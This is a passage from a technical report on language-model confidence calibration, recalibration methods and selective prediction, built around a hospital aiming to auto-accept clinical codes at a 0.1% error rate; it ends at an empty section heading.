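A gap of 0.1 points between two averages doesn't show that each level of confidence is accurate. GPT-5.6-sol's confidence was only 8.5 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Its confidence averaged about 93% overall, so it must have averaged about 85% on the portraits the model got wrong.

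Confident mistakes can be a small share of all answers. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), models named the author of a text and stated their confidence. Claude Fable 5.2 named the wrong person at a confidence of 80% or more in 0.3% of all its answers, Claude Opus 5.5 in 0.4%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 5.1%. Both Claude models tended to understate their confidence. The error rate among accepted answers is higher, because it is these shares divided by the acceptance rate. If a fifth of Fable 5.2's answers reached 80%, 1.5% of the accepted ones would be wrong.

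Calibration depends on the prompt as well as the model. Hsiao had ten flagship models judge the factual accuracy of 2,700 claims and summaries, first with a basic prompt and then with a longer one. The longer prompt warned the model that it had been overconfident before and told it to argue both sides. This lowered the calibration error of all ten models. It reduced older models' accuracy by 1.8 points on average but raised newer models' accuracy by 0.7.

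But the newer models were not better calibrated to begin with. With the basic prompt, their calibration errors averaged 11.0%, compared with 11.3% for the older models. With the longer prompt, the newer models averaged 7.9% and the older ones 6.7%. GPT-4o's error with that prompt was 4.1%, lower than GPT-5.2's 7.6% and GPT-5.4's 9.1%. An operator who changes the model or the prompt should therefore measure calibration again.

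Other tasks still produce large gaps between stated confidence and accuracy. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) asked a frontier model to estimate its chance of resolving each of 87 open mathematical problems. The model's estimates averaged 62%, but it resolved 10% of the problems. *MSQA* (2026) found that most models answering questions about unfamiliar cultures were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they stated confidence above 90%.

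### The data-room audit

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) provides the most direct evidence against relying on high stated confidence. The study tested six companies' flagship models as financial analysts. Sánchez wrote a folder of synthetic filings, credit memos and committee minutes, and 41 questions that each take two to five linked look-ups to answer. A question might require finding which version of an investment mandate was in force on a certain date and whether it allowed a purchase.

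Each model answered every question three times with only the relevant documents in the folder and three times with the full folder, which also contained many other documents. It searched with its own tools and had to return an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a list of evidence files. If it ran out of search budget, it still had to answer, as happened for 55% of Fable 5's answers with the full folder. The table covers the answers with a stated confidence of 90 or more.

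| Model | Relevant documents only: answers | Mean stated | Right | Full folder: answers | Mean stated | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 97 | 94.5% | 94.8% | 81 | 93.5% | 88.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 98 | 94.8% | 92.9% | 85 | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 105 | 94.4% | 95.2% | 76 | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 122 | 99.9% | 85.2% | 103 | 99.0% | 79.6% |
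| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 104 | 97.6% | 85.6% | 101 | 97.4% | 78.2% |

Fable 5 was almost perfectly calibrated in this range when it had only the relevant documents, and overconfident by 4.6 points with the full folder. GPT-5.6-sol was overconfident by 15.6 and 17.0 points in the same two conditions. With only the relevant documents, it gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of at least 90, an extreme case of the bunching described earlier. The three models that stated the highest confidence were right least often. With a threshold of 97, an operator would have accepted many answers from them and few from the better-calibrated models, so a threshold chosen for one model can't be reused for another.

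GPT-5.6-sol is the model that was within 0.1 points in the portrait study. Sánchez also gave it and Fable 5 a simpler chart-reading quiz, so average confidence and accuracy can be compared on four tasks.

| Task | GPT-5.6-sol: stated | Right | Fable 5: stated | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits (Kim and colleagues) | 92.9% | 92.8% | 82.9% | 88.6% |
| Charts (Sánchez) | 97.9% | 97.1% | 89.3% | 97.1% |
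| Relevant documents only | 98.5% | 82.9% | 91.8% | 89.4% |
| Full folder | 97.7% | 78.9% | 88.2% | 80.5% |

GPT-5.6-sol's confidence dropped for portraits but stayed at about 98% across the other three tasks, while its accuracy on those three fell from 97% to 79%. The model looked calibrated on the charts because they were easy enough for 98% to be about right. Fable 5 was underconfident on the two easier tasks and overconfident on the hardest. Whether a model is well calibrated therefore depends partly on how hard the test is, so the hospital can learn little about calibration on its own notes from someone else's benchmark.

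Flaws in the grading and in some questions make these error rates less reliable. The grading program counted an answer as correct if it contained an accepted wording or a number close enough to the expected one. It sometimes rejected correct answers written in a form that wasn't on its list, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". When Sánchez ran a version that recognized more equivalent forms, 46 answers across the six models and two conditions changed from wrong to right. Two of the 41 questions were also defective, and a third required a detail it didn't ask for.

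These mistakes inflate the apparent overconfidence, but they probably don't explain GPT-5.6-sol's result. To match its stated confidence of 98.5% on relevant documents, it could have made only about 2 errors in 123 answers. The grader counted 21, so about 19 of them would have to be grading mistakes. If the 46 changes were split evenly, they would remove about 4 errors from each model in each condition, and the two defective questions account for at most 6 more. Fable 5's result is more sensitive to these mistakes because it had only 5 errors in its 97 high-confidence answers on relevant documents, and removing 3 of them would make it underconfident.

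Across all six models, 72% of the wrong answers given with the full folder had a stated confidence of 80 or more. Under a provisional regrading, that share falls to about half. Sánchez concludes that a substantial number of confident errors remain under every scoring method, though their exact share is uncertain.

Grading errors also make very low error rates hard to measure. If all 46 changes were justified, the grader had mislabelled about 3% of the 1,468 answers it scored, which is thirty times the error rate the hospital wants to detect. Measuring an error rate of 1 in 1,000 requires an answer key that is wrong far less often than that, but in clinical coding, two experts may disagree more often than the model errs.

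### What small samples can show about a 0.1% target

A small sample can show that a score is badly overconfident. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on forecasting questions. One Claude model made 20 forecasts with a confidence of 90% or more and got 14 right. If its average stated confidence of about 95% had been accurate and the forecasts independent, the chance of 6 or more errors would have been less than 1 in 1,000.

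Showing that a score is accurate near certainty is much harder. Fable 5 made 5 errors in the 97 answers on relevant documents that it stated at 90 or more. If the errors are independent, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate is about 1.7% to 11.6%, so accepting all such answers would not meet a 0.1% target. Answers stated at 99 or 100 could still have a much lower error rate, but the published results group them with answers stated at 90.

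Even if all 97 answers had been independent and correct, the true error rate could still have been as high as 3%. The answers are not independent, because each question appears three times and a model may repeat the same mistake. If the three answers to a question were always all correct or all wrong, the sample would amount to at most 41 independent cases, and the limit would be about 7%.

GPT-5.2's result on the proofs has the same weakness. There were only 200 problems, and the model presumably gave its top rating to fewer than that. Even with all 200, chance could move the measured accuracy about 3 points above or below a true accuracy of 95%, so a gap of 0.8 points is partly luck. Even 200 error-free answers would not establish an accuracy of 99.9%. If top-rated answers were right 99.9% of the time, the chance of seeing no errors in 200 would be 82%, but if they were right only 99% of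 the time, it would still be 13%.

None of these studies shows that any model's stated confidence is accurate to within 0.1 points near certainty. The optimistic ones support the weaker conclusion that some frontier models give useful probabilities between 25% and 95% on some tasks.

### Correcting the scores

An operator who finds that a score is overconfident can try to correct it. Recalibration methods use labelled answers to learn a function that turns each original score into a more accurate one. The three most common start from different assumptions about the shape of that function. Two of them work with log-odds:

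logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)).

A confidence of 90% has log-odds of 2.2, 99% has 4.6 and 99.9% has 6.9, so each extra nine adds about 2.3. The operator converts log-odds x back to a probability with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number T:

new score = σ(logit(p) / T).

If T is above 1, every score moves toward 50%. An operator who has the model's raw scores for several options divides each one by T before converting them to probabilities.

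Platt scaling has two adjustable numbers, a slope a and a shift b:

new score = σ(a × logit(p) + b).

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher original score should never map to a lower corrected score. It sorts the labelled answers by score and fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error, merging neighboring groups whenever the higher-scoring group is less accurate.

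These methods can greatly reduce average calibration error. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tested all three on stated confidence. For Gemma3-1B on one set of questions, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 0.687 to 0.262, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030. Temperature scaling could not reduce it further because the model was highly confident although its accuracy was close to chance, and the method never moves a score from above 50% to below it. Isotonic regression had a similar ECE to Platt scaling but reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3, leaving the operator fewer thresholds to choose from.

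Near certainty, the corrected score depends mostly on the assumed shape. Suppose the hospital labels equal numbers of notes at two confidence levels. Those stated at 90% are right 85% of the time and those stated at 99% are right 95% of the time. A new note then arrives with a stated confidence of 99.99%, higher than any in the sample. The fitted methods give it these chances of error:

| Method | Fitted values | Estimated chance of error |
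|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | T = 1.42 | 0.15% |
| Platt scaling | a = 0.50, b = 0.63 | 0.5% |
| Isotonic regression | Top step at 95% | 5% |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than thirty, and the hospital can't use the labelled notes to choose between them at 99.99%. With temperature scaling, it could reach its 0.1% target by setting the threshold for accepting notes slightly above 99.99% stated confidence. With Platt scaling, the threshold would have to be above 99.999%, and with isotonic regression the hospital couldn't accept any notes.

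More data from the middle of the scale won't settle this. Errors are common there, so they determine T, a and b, and the formula then extrapolates to high confidence, where there are almost no errors to check it against. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) warns that Platt scaling's fixed shape pushes probabilities away from the center and can cause overconfidence. But according to *Labels in Extremes* (2024), Platt scaling has only two parameters to fit, so it suits small samples better than isotonic regression, which can overfit them.

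Isotonic regression fails differently when the labelled sample includes the highest scores. If every note has a distinct score, the method assigns 100% confidence to every score above that of the highest-scoring error, because all the labelled notes above it were right. When many notes share a score, the result depends on chance. If 100 labelled notes share the top score and its true error rate is 1%, there is a 37% chance that none is wrong, in which case the method assigns that score 100% confidence.

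Correction methods also disagree when applied to a real model. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) corrected the confidence of the Laya decision model. In one group of tasks, the median original confidence was 0.999. Isotonic regression lowered the top scores to about 0.89, which was the accuracy of the most confident answers. The fitted Platt curve, with a slope of 0.25 and a shift of −0.45, turns 0.999 into about 0.78. Temperature scaling, which used the probabilities of all the options, spread the middle 80% of answers between 0.41 and 0.93. None of these corrected scores is close to 0.999, so an operator with a very strict target would accept none of these answers.

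Even a perfect correction can't add information that the original score lacks. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 but is right only 80% of the time, because it confuses minutes with hours in the other 20%. Correcting 0.9 to 0.8 reduces the ECE to zero, but the Brier score only falls from 0.17 to 0.16. The remaining 0.16 comes from giving right and wrong answers the same score, even though anyone could tell them apart by looking for time conversions.

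Temperature scaling of a single score, and Platt scaling with a positive slope, also keep the answers in the same order. If the hospital accepts the 80,000 highest-scoring notes, it accepts the same notes, with the same wrong codes, before and after scaling.

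## Ranking errors and declining to answer

To remove errors from its 80,000 accepted notes, the hospital needs a score that ranks the notes better. Researchers in selective prediction study how good the ranking must be, and how many cases an operator must decline, to reach a given error rate.

### From Chow's rule to deep networks

No rule does better than Chow's cost rule if the operator knows each answer's exact chance of error. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that this no longer holds when the estimated chances contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Suppose answers scored 0.99 are wrong 1 time in 2,000 for notes coded as asthma but 1 time in 50 for notes coded as sepsis. A stricter threshold for sepsis lets the hospital accept the asthma codes at that score and decline the sepsis codes, which a single threshold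 can't do. But the hospital needs enough labelled notes of each kind to set each threshold.

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies the trade-off between acceptance rate and accepted error rate, which it calls the risk-coverage trade-off. It focuses especially on the extreme case where the system must never make an error on a case it accepts. Its strategy keeps every candidate rule that classifies all the training examples correctly, and accepts a new case only if all of those rules agree. If the number of candidate rules is finite and one of them is always right, the strategy makes no errors on the cases it accepts, and the share it declines shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples.

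With infinitely many candidate rules, guaranteeing zero errors can require declining every case. El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed a distribution of cases where this happens for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. They warned that very small error targets may in general force very high rejection rates. Their distribution is a worst case, and they also proved that the strategy accepts a useful share of cases drawn from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters. But all these results assume that some candidate rule is always right, which can't hold for clinical notes if two experts would assign different codes to the same note.

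In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) let the user choose an error rate for an already trained network, rather than requiring zero errors. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they could guarantee a 2% error rate with 99.9% probability while the network accepted almost 60% of the photographs, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's five best guesses. That was a striking result for 2017, but 2% is twenty times the hospital's target.

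Accepting only cases whose chance of error is below a cut-off is the best policy under a cost rule or an error limit. Franc and colleagues proved that this policy also minimizes errors when the operator must accept a fixed share of cases. With an error limit or a fixed share, the operator may have to choose at random among cases tied at the cut-off.

Ties matter because stated confidence clusters heavily on a few values. Suppose 40,000 notes each have a 1 in 2,000 chance of error, and another 40,000, all tied at a lower score, each have a 3 in 1,000 chance. Accepting the first group gives 20 expected errors, and a target of 1 in 1,000 allows 40, which leaves room for 20 more. Each tied note adds 0.003 expected errors but raises the allowance by only 0.001, so it uses up 0.002 of the remaining 20. The hospital can therefore accept 10,000 of the tied notes, picked at random, and must review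 the other 30,000. If the first group had an error rate of 3 in 1,000, random selection wouldn't help, because any random part of it would have the same expected error rate.

### Drawing the curve by hand

A risk-coverage curve shows the accepted error rate at every possible acceptance rate. To draw one, sort the answers by score, accept them one at a time from the top, and recompute the error rate after each. The ten invented cases from the start of the report give this curve:

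| Acceptance rate | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer added | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Errors so far | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Accepted error rate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 20% | 17% | 14% | 25% | 22% | 30% |

The curve always ends at the base error rate, here 30%. It falls between errors because each correct answer lowers the error rate among the answers counted so far.

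Researchers usually compress the curve into one number, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). For N answers, it is the average of the accepted error rates R₁ to R_N:

AURC = (R₁ + … + R_N) / N.

This is 0.153 for the ten cases, and lower is better. Putting the three wrong answers last would give 0.065, and random orders would average 0.30. Some researchers subtract the value for the perfect order so that a model doesn't look bad at ranking merely because it makes many mistakes. Here that leaves an excess of 0.088.

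Franc and colleagues point out that the area is the expected error rate among accepted answers when the acceptance rate is picked uniformly at random. The hospital instead wants the highest acceptance rate that keeps the error rate to 0.1%, so the area can favor the wrong score. For example, the hospital might compare two scores on its 100,000 notes, 5,000 of which have the wrong code.

| | Score A | Score B |
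|---|---|---|
| Top of the order | 450 errors spread evenly over 90,000 notes | No errors in 50,000 notes |
| Rest of the order | 4,550 errors in 10,000 notes | 5,000 errors spread evenly over 50,000 notes |
| AURC | 0.007 | 0.015 |
| AUROC | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Notes accepted at 0.1% error | Almost none | About 50,500 |

Score A has half the area of score B and a much better AUROC, because it puts 91% of the errors in the lowest-scored tenth of the notes. But 1 in 200 of the remaining notes is wrong, even among those with the highest scores, so no useful threshold meets the target. Score B is mediocre over most of its range, but it would let the hospital automate half its work while meeting the target. Anyone choosing a score for a strict target should look at the left end of the curve, although published plots often have too few answers there to be reliable.

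### Calibration without selection, and selection without calibration

Seven of ten answers are again right. One score gives 0.8 to five answers, four of them right, and 0.6 to the other five, three of them right. This score is perfectly calibrated, but even with the strictest threshold that accepts any answers, one of the five accepted answers is wrong.

Suppose another score gives 0.99 to all seven right answers and 0.98 to all three wrong ones. Its average confidence is 98.7%, but only 70% of the answers are right, so it is badly overconfident. A threshold of 0.985 still accepts every right answer and no wrong one.

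Luo and colleagues use this difference to argue that models meant for selective prediction should learn to rank their answers. They tested the idea by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with three rewards. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A calibration reward also subtracts the squared difference between stated confidence and outcome, as in the Brier score. Their reward ranks a batch of answers by stated confidence and gives higher-ranked answers more weight. It then adds the weight of each right answer and subtracts the weight of each wrong one.

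The weights come from the AURC. An error near the top of the order raises the error rate at almost every acceptance rate, while an error at the bottom raises it only when every answer is accepted. In a batch of ten, the most confident answer has a weight of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9, and the least confident has a weight of 0.1. A wrong answer at the top therefore adds about 29 times as much to the AURC as one at the bottom.

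The table shows results on HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, after training on the same kind of question. The researchers compared average confidence only on questions that all three versions got right or all three got wrong, so differences in accuracy don't affect the average confidence columns.

| Reward | ECE | AURC | Accuracy of the most confident 10% | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
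|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| With calibration | 0.05 | 0.51 | 53.5% | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| With ranking | 0.24 | 0.44 | 66.0% | 0.89 | 0.52 |

The calibration reward nearly eliminated the calibration error, but the model's confidence was only 6 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones. With the ranking reward, that gap was 37 points, though the model was worse calibrated. The ranking reward's advantage was much smaller after training on mathematics, where the most confident 10% of answers were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the calibration reward.

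Luo and colleagues also ran a stricter test, with a target accuracy of 75% on medical exam questions. They used the versions trained on HotPotQA, all of which answered 57% to 59% of these questions correctly. They chose each threshold on 1,272 questions and tested it on 1,273 others. The version trained only on right answers did not reach the target at any threshold. The version trained for calibration accepted 1.4% of the test questions and got 72.2% of those right, and the version trained for ranking accepted 3.0% and got 78.9% right.

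Those percentages are 13 right answers out of 18 and 30 out of 38. If one more of its 18 answers had been right, the calibrated version would have exceeded the target, and 30 out of 38 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 63% to 90%. The ranking version's threshold was also 1.0, the top of its scale, so an operator who wanted fewer errors couldn't make it stricter. A target of 75% accuracy allows 250 errors per thousand answers, while the hospital's allows one. The researchers acknowledge that a lower AURC doesn't guarantee a higher acceptance rate at any particular target, and suggest training for the target itself when the operator knows it in advance. The experiment supports ranking as a training goal, but it was too small and its target too loose to show that such training helps at very low error rates.

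### How little a perfect ranking would decline

It might seem that a very strict target forces any system to decline most cases. A perfect ranking would decline very few. Let e be the base error rate, α the target and d the share of cases declined. At best, every declined case is an error, so errors make up e − d of all cases after declining, and the accepted cases make up 1 − d. The target then requires

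(e − d) / (1 − d) ≤ α,

which rearranges to

d ≥ (e − α) / (1 − α).

With a base error rate of 5% and a target of 0.1%, the minimum is 0.049 / 0.999, or 4.9%. The hospital would send 4,905 notes to people and accept the other 95,095, including 95 with errors. A target of 1 in 100,000, which is a hundred times stricter, would raise the minimum only to 5.0%. When the target is far below the base error rate, the minimum is almost equal to the base error rate.

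The limit on automation is therefore the quality of the ranking. Under its plan to review 20,000 notes, the hospital can review about 15,000 correct codes unnecessarily but can accept almost no wrong ones.

A simple model gives a sense of how good the ranking has to be. Assume that the scores of right answers follow a bell curve, that the scores of wrong answers follow another of the same width, and that only the distance between the two varies. With a 5% base error rate and a 0.1% target, the hospital could accept the following shares:

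| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 0.7% | 18% | 47% | 83% | 95% |

To automate 80% of its notes, the hospital would need an AUROC of almost 0.99. With the 0.88 that Dai and Wang measured for GPT-5.2's stated confidence, it could automate about 11%. Real scores don't follow bell curves, and two scores with the same AUROC can give very different results at a strict target, as scores A and B show. Bunched scores usually give worse results than the table suggests, because the table is based on bell curves, where the operator can always find a stricter threshold.

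A test on insurance documents, presented at the COLING conference on computational linguistics in 2025, shows how a model's ranking and calibration can differ in quality in real work. Insurers often receive a continuous stream of scanned pages that must be split into separate documents. A model classifies each page as continuing the previous document or starting a new one, and a stream counts as correct only if every page is classified correctly. The test used 7,500 real streams of medical records, police reports and legal contracts. It compared Mistral-7B, a language model trained further for the task, with XGBoost, an older method that combines many decision trees.

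XGBoost's confidence was better calibrated than that of Mistral, which was overconfident. But with thresholds set so that 98% of accepted streams were correct, Mistral could process about 40% of the streams automatically and XGBoost only about 10%. Standard corrections reduced the calibration error for single pages from 5% to 2% but did not make whole streams safer to accept.

Part of Mistral's advantage came from being right more often, so the comparison doesn't isolate ranking. Still, an operator who had picked the better calibrated system would have automated a quarter as much. Mistral's own ranking was far from perfect. It got about 80% of streams entirely right, so by the formula, an operator with a perfect ranking could have met a 2% error target by declining only 18% of streams. With Mistral's actual ranking, the operator would have had to decline about 60%, and most of those streams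 were correct.

### When the best-ranked answers include errors

When the target error rate is very low, an operator accepts only the answers ranked most confident, so ranking errors near the top do the most damage. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using general trivia and two sets of medical and biological questions. It compares scores that measure how spread out a model's output is, including semantic entropy, with a probe that predicts whether the model will be right.

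Neither kind of score was always better. On trivia, semantic entropy had the higher AUROC for Llama (0.884 against 0.813) and Ministral. The probe had the higher AUROC for Qwen (0.888 against 0.844), and the two tied for Gemma. Semantic entropy did worse on Qwen because many of Qwen's answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero, the most confident value possible. The probe gave those answers a range of scores and often rated the wrong ones as riskier.

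Such ties limit how low the error rate among accepted answers can go. For Ministral on biomedical questions, the entropy scores didn't bring the error rate below 15% at any useful acceptance rate. When the researchers set thresholds for strict error targets on held-out questions, the error rate on new questions stayed well above those targets. Part of the excess may come from their method, which substitutes the base error rate whenever a threshold accepts no answers.

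Combining the entropy score with the probe lowered the error floor and kept error rates closer to their targets in most comparisons, but not reliably for semantic entropy on the hardest medical questions. The combination works because the two scores make partly different mistakes. The strictest target in the study was 5% and the models were small, so the results do not establish how much a probe would help at targets between 1% and 0.1%.

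The probe also requires labelled answers. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, trained a scorer without any. They had a model answer each question at least twice and trained the scorer to predict, from the model's activations for one answer, whether another would match it. They then adjusted the scores with isotonic regression. Unlike isotonic regression, training a new scorer can change the order of the answers. Across five tasks and nine reasoning models, the learned scores separated right from wrong answers better and improved selective prediction. But the scorer learns to predict agreement, so it will score a mistake that the model makes every time like a right answer.

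### Why models guess, and what prompts can change

An operator can also let the model decide when to decline. Models tend not to decline, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes this partly to how developers grade them. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing scores better on average than declining whenever p is above 0.

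Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly and have a 1 in 5 chance of guessing each of the rest. The first model declines to answer the other 30, so it scores 70 and makes no errors. The second guesses, so on average it scores 76, makes 24 errors, and ranks higher on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers. If the leaderboard also deducted 3 points for each error, the penalty that corresponds to a 75% confidence target, the first model would still score 70 and the second would average 4.

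Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but might still score "I don't know" below a passable answer containing a falsehood. The paper argues that adding a few special tests for false statements won't change much as long as the main tests reward guessing. It therefore proposes that the main tests state confidence targets, so that researchers can check whether a model declines more often as the target rises, which the paper calls behavioral calibration. A model could pass this check without stating a probability.

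The argument shows which strategy is best under ordinary grading, but not how much of any model's overconfidence comes from this incentive. Luo and colleagues' experiment is consistent with it, since the version rewarded only for right answers had an average stated confidence of 0.98 on its wrong answers. But that reward also gave the model no incentive to report its confidence accurately.

Prompts can change the incentive to answer without any training. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4. They also asked for a stated confidence and added five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. Whenever a model declined, they asked again and required a best guess. These guesses show whether the model had declined questions it would have gotten wrong or had just answered fewer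 questions.

On PopQA, a set of factual questions, many of them about obscure people and things, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions with an ordinary prompt and got 53% of those wrong. With the new prompt, it answered 56% and got 36% of those wrong. It declined 64% of the questions it would have gotten wrong and still answered 81% of those it could get right. A simple instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain reduced the error rate to 22%, but the model then answered only 29% of the questions. With the same instruction, Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2%.

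An ordinary threshold on stated confidence did about as well as the full prompt in some cases. The researchers compared the two at equal acceptance rates:

| Model | Acceptance rate | Error rate with the full prompt | Error rate with a confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 35.5% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45% | 51.5% | 57.1% |

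The threshold was better than the prompt for GPT-5 mini, the prompt was clearly better for Llama, and the two were nearly equal for Gemini. All of these error rates are hundreds of times the hospital's target. PopQA is much harder for these models than coding notes is for the hospital's system, so that system's error rates can't be inferred from these, but it may respond to payoffs in a similar way.

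With the original payoffs, answering has the higher expected score only if the chance of being right is above 70%. A model that knew its own chances and followed the payoffs would therefore have an error rate below 30%, but none of the three models did. Zong and colleagues then changed one payoff at a time for GPT-5 mini. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 moves the break-even point to 99.4%, but the error rate among the model's answers hardly changed, going from 41.8% to 42.5%. This fits the finding of Wang, Zhou and colleagues that models fail to decline when penalties rise. Raising the reward for declining from 0.4 points to 40 reduced the error rate from 41.8% to 28.5%.

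GPT-5 mini didn't follow the payoffs it was given. When declining earned 40 points and a right answer earned 1, answering was never worthwhile, yet the model still answered 68% of the questions it could get right. The numbers in the prompt made it more cautious but didn't set a definite cut-off, so an operator can't get an error rate of 1 in 1,000 by writing the matching penalty into the instructions.

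## Confident errors and whether a second check removes them

A confidence threshold can only remove errors that score below it. A confident error is a wrong answer that scores as high as most correct answers, so a threshold strict enough to exclude it would also exclude most correct answers.

### The floor under the accepted error rate

Suppose 60,000 of the hospital's 100,000 notes get the maximum confidence score, and 300 of those have the wrong code. The strictest threshold that accepts any notes accepts exactly these 60,000, for an error rate of 0.5%. Lowering the threshold would reduce that rate only if lower-scoring notes were more reliable, which would be strange for a confidence score. No threshold on this score will therefore meet the hospital's target of 1 in 1,000, which allows only 60 errors in 60,000 notes.

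To get below this floor, the hospital needs new information about the 60,000 notes, and a second check is a way to get it. Let f be the error rate before the check, u the share of wrong codes that the check misses, and v the share of right codes that it flags by mistake. If people review every flagged note, the error rate among the remaining notes is

f·u / (f·u + (1 − f)(1 − v)).

When v is small, this is close to f·u. To cut the error rate from 0.5% to 0.1%, the check can miss only about 20% of the confident errors, and to reach 1 in 100,000 it can miss only 0.2%. A check that flags right and wrong codes equally often does not change the error rate.

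A check's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its value. The hospital's system makes 5,000 errors a month, and 4,700 of them are outside the top group, where people will find them anyway. A checker that catches all 4,700 but misses the 300 confident errors judges 99.7% of notes correctly without catching any of the errors it was needed for.

### Errors on questions the model can answer

Models make confident errors even on questions they can answer, so filling gaps in their knowledge through more training may not remove all of these errors. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak et al., 2025) found such errors using two slightly odd prompts, and *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman et al., 2025) repeated the search with more natural ones.

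Both teams first asked a model each factual question six times, once taking the most probable token at every step and five times with some randomness. They counted an answer as known only if all six attempts were right. In *HACK*, the models met this standard on about two thirds of the questions in one set and a third of those in a harder set.

The researchers then asked the known questions again with a different introduction. Llama-3.1-8B had consistently named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when instructed to be truthful and accurate. With the natural prompts, the models got roughly 4% to 11% of the known questions wrong.

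*HACK* checked that the models had the knowledge by shifting their activations in a direction associated with correct answers. On the easier set, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions whose answers the models knew, compared with 5% to 7% of the errors on questions they had never answered correctly.

Both papers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they used the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. In *HACK*, between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions were on the certain side of the cut-off, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. Multiplying the lowest of these shares by the lowest error rate on known questions, and the highest by the highest, suggests that models got roughly 0.3% to 5% of all known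 questions wrong with certainty, and even 0.3% is three times the hospital's target.

"Certain" is a low bar here, though, because the cut-off for one model was a token probability of 0.5. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same value to define an overconfident error on multiple-choice questions. An operator with a strict target would send answers with probabilities that low to a person anyway, so these studies don't measure how many errors would pass a cut-off of 0.999. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* does show that post-training can make a model assign higher probabilities to its errors. About 20% of the original Mistral-7B's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, whereas about 20% of the assistant version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

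The 9% to 43% figure shouldn't be applied to current frontier models, because the models in both papers date from 2024, have 7 to 27 billion parameters, and answered in a few words without reasoning first. Gemma-2-27B was at least as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version, so size alone didn't help within that range. Current frontier models do make confident errors, as Sánchez's audit of financial analysis showed, but the audit did not test whether they could have answered the same questions correctly in another setting.

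*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of very easy tasks, comes closer to showing that. It has 544 questions in groups of four close variants. In one question, a model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. When a model had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. The best of them reached 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) names that model as GPT-6.2 Astra.

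Yet each of the five models succeeded at least once in every group. They had the ability but did not use it reliably, much like the small models that knew about the polar bear. The test measures correctness, so it doesn't show how confident the models were when they failed.

Kelly and colleagues also kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had failed in four tries, so the failure rates overstate how often models fail on ordinary easy work. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. These results are more concerning for a hospital whose system reads scanned notes as images than for one whose notes are typed.

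### What independence is worth

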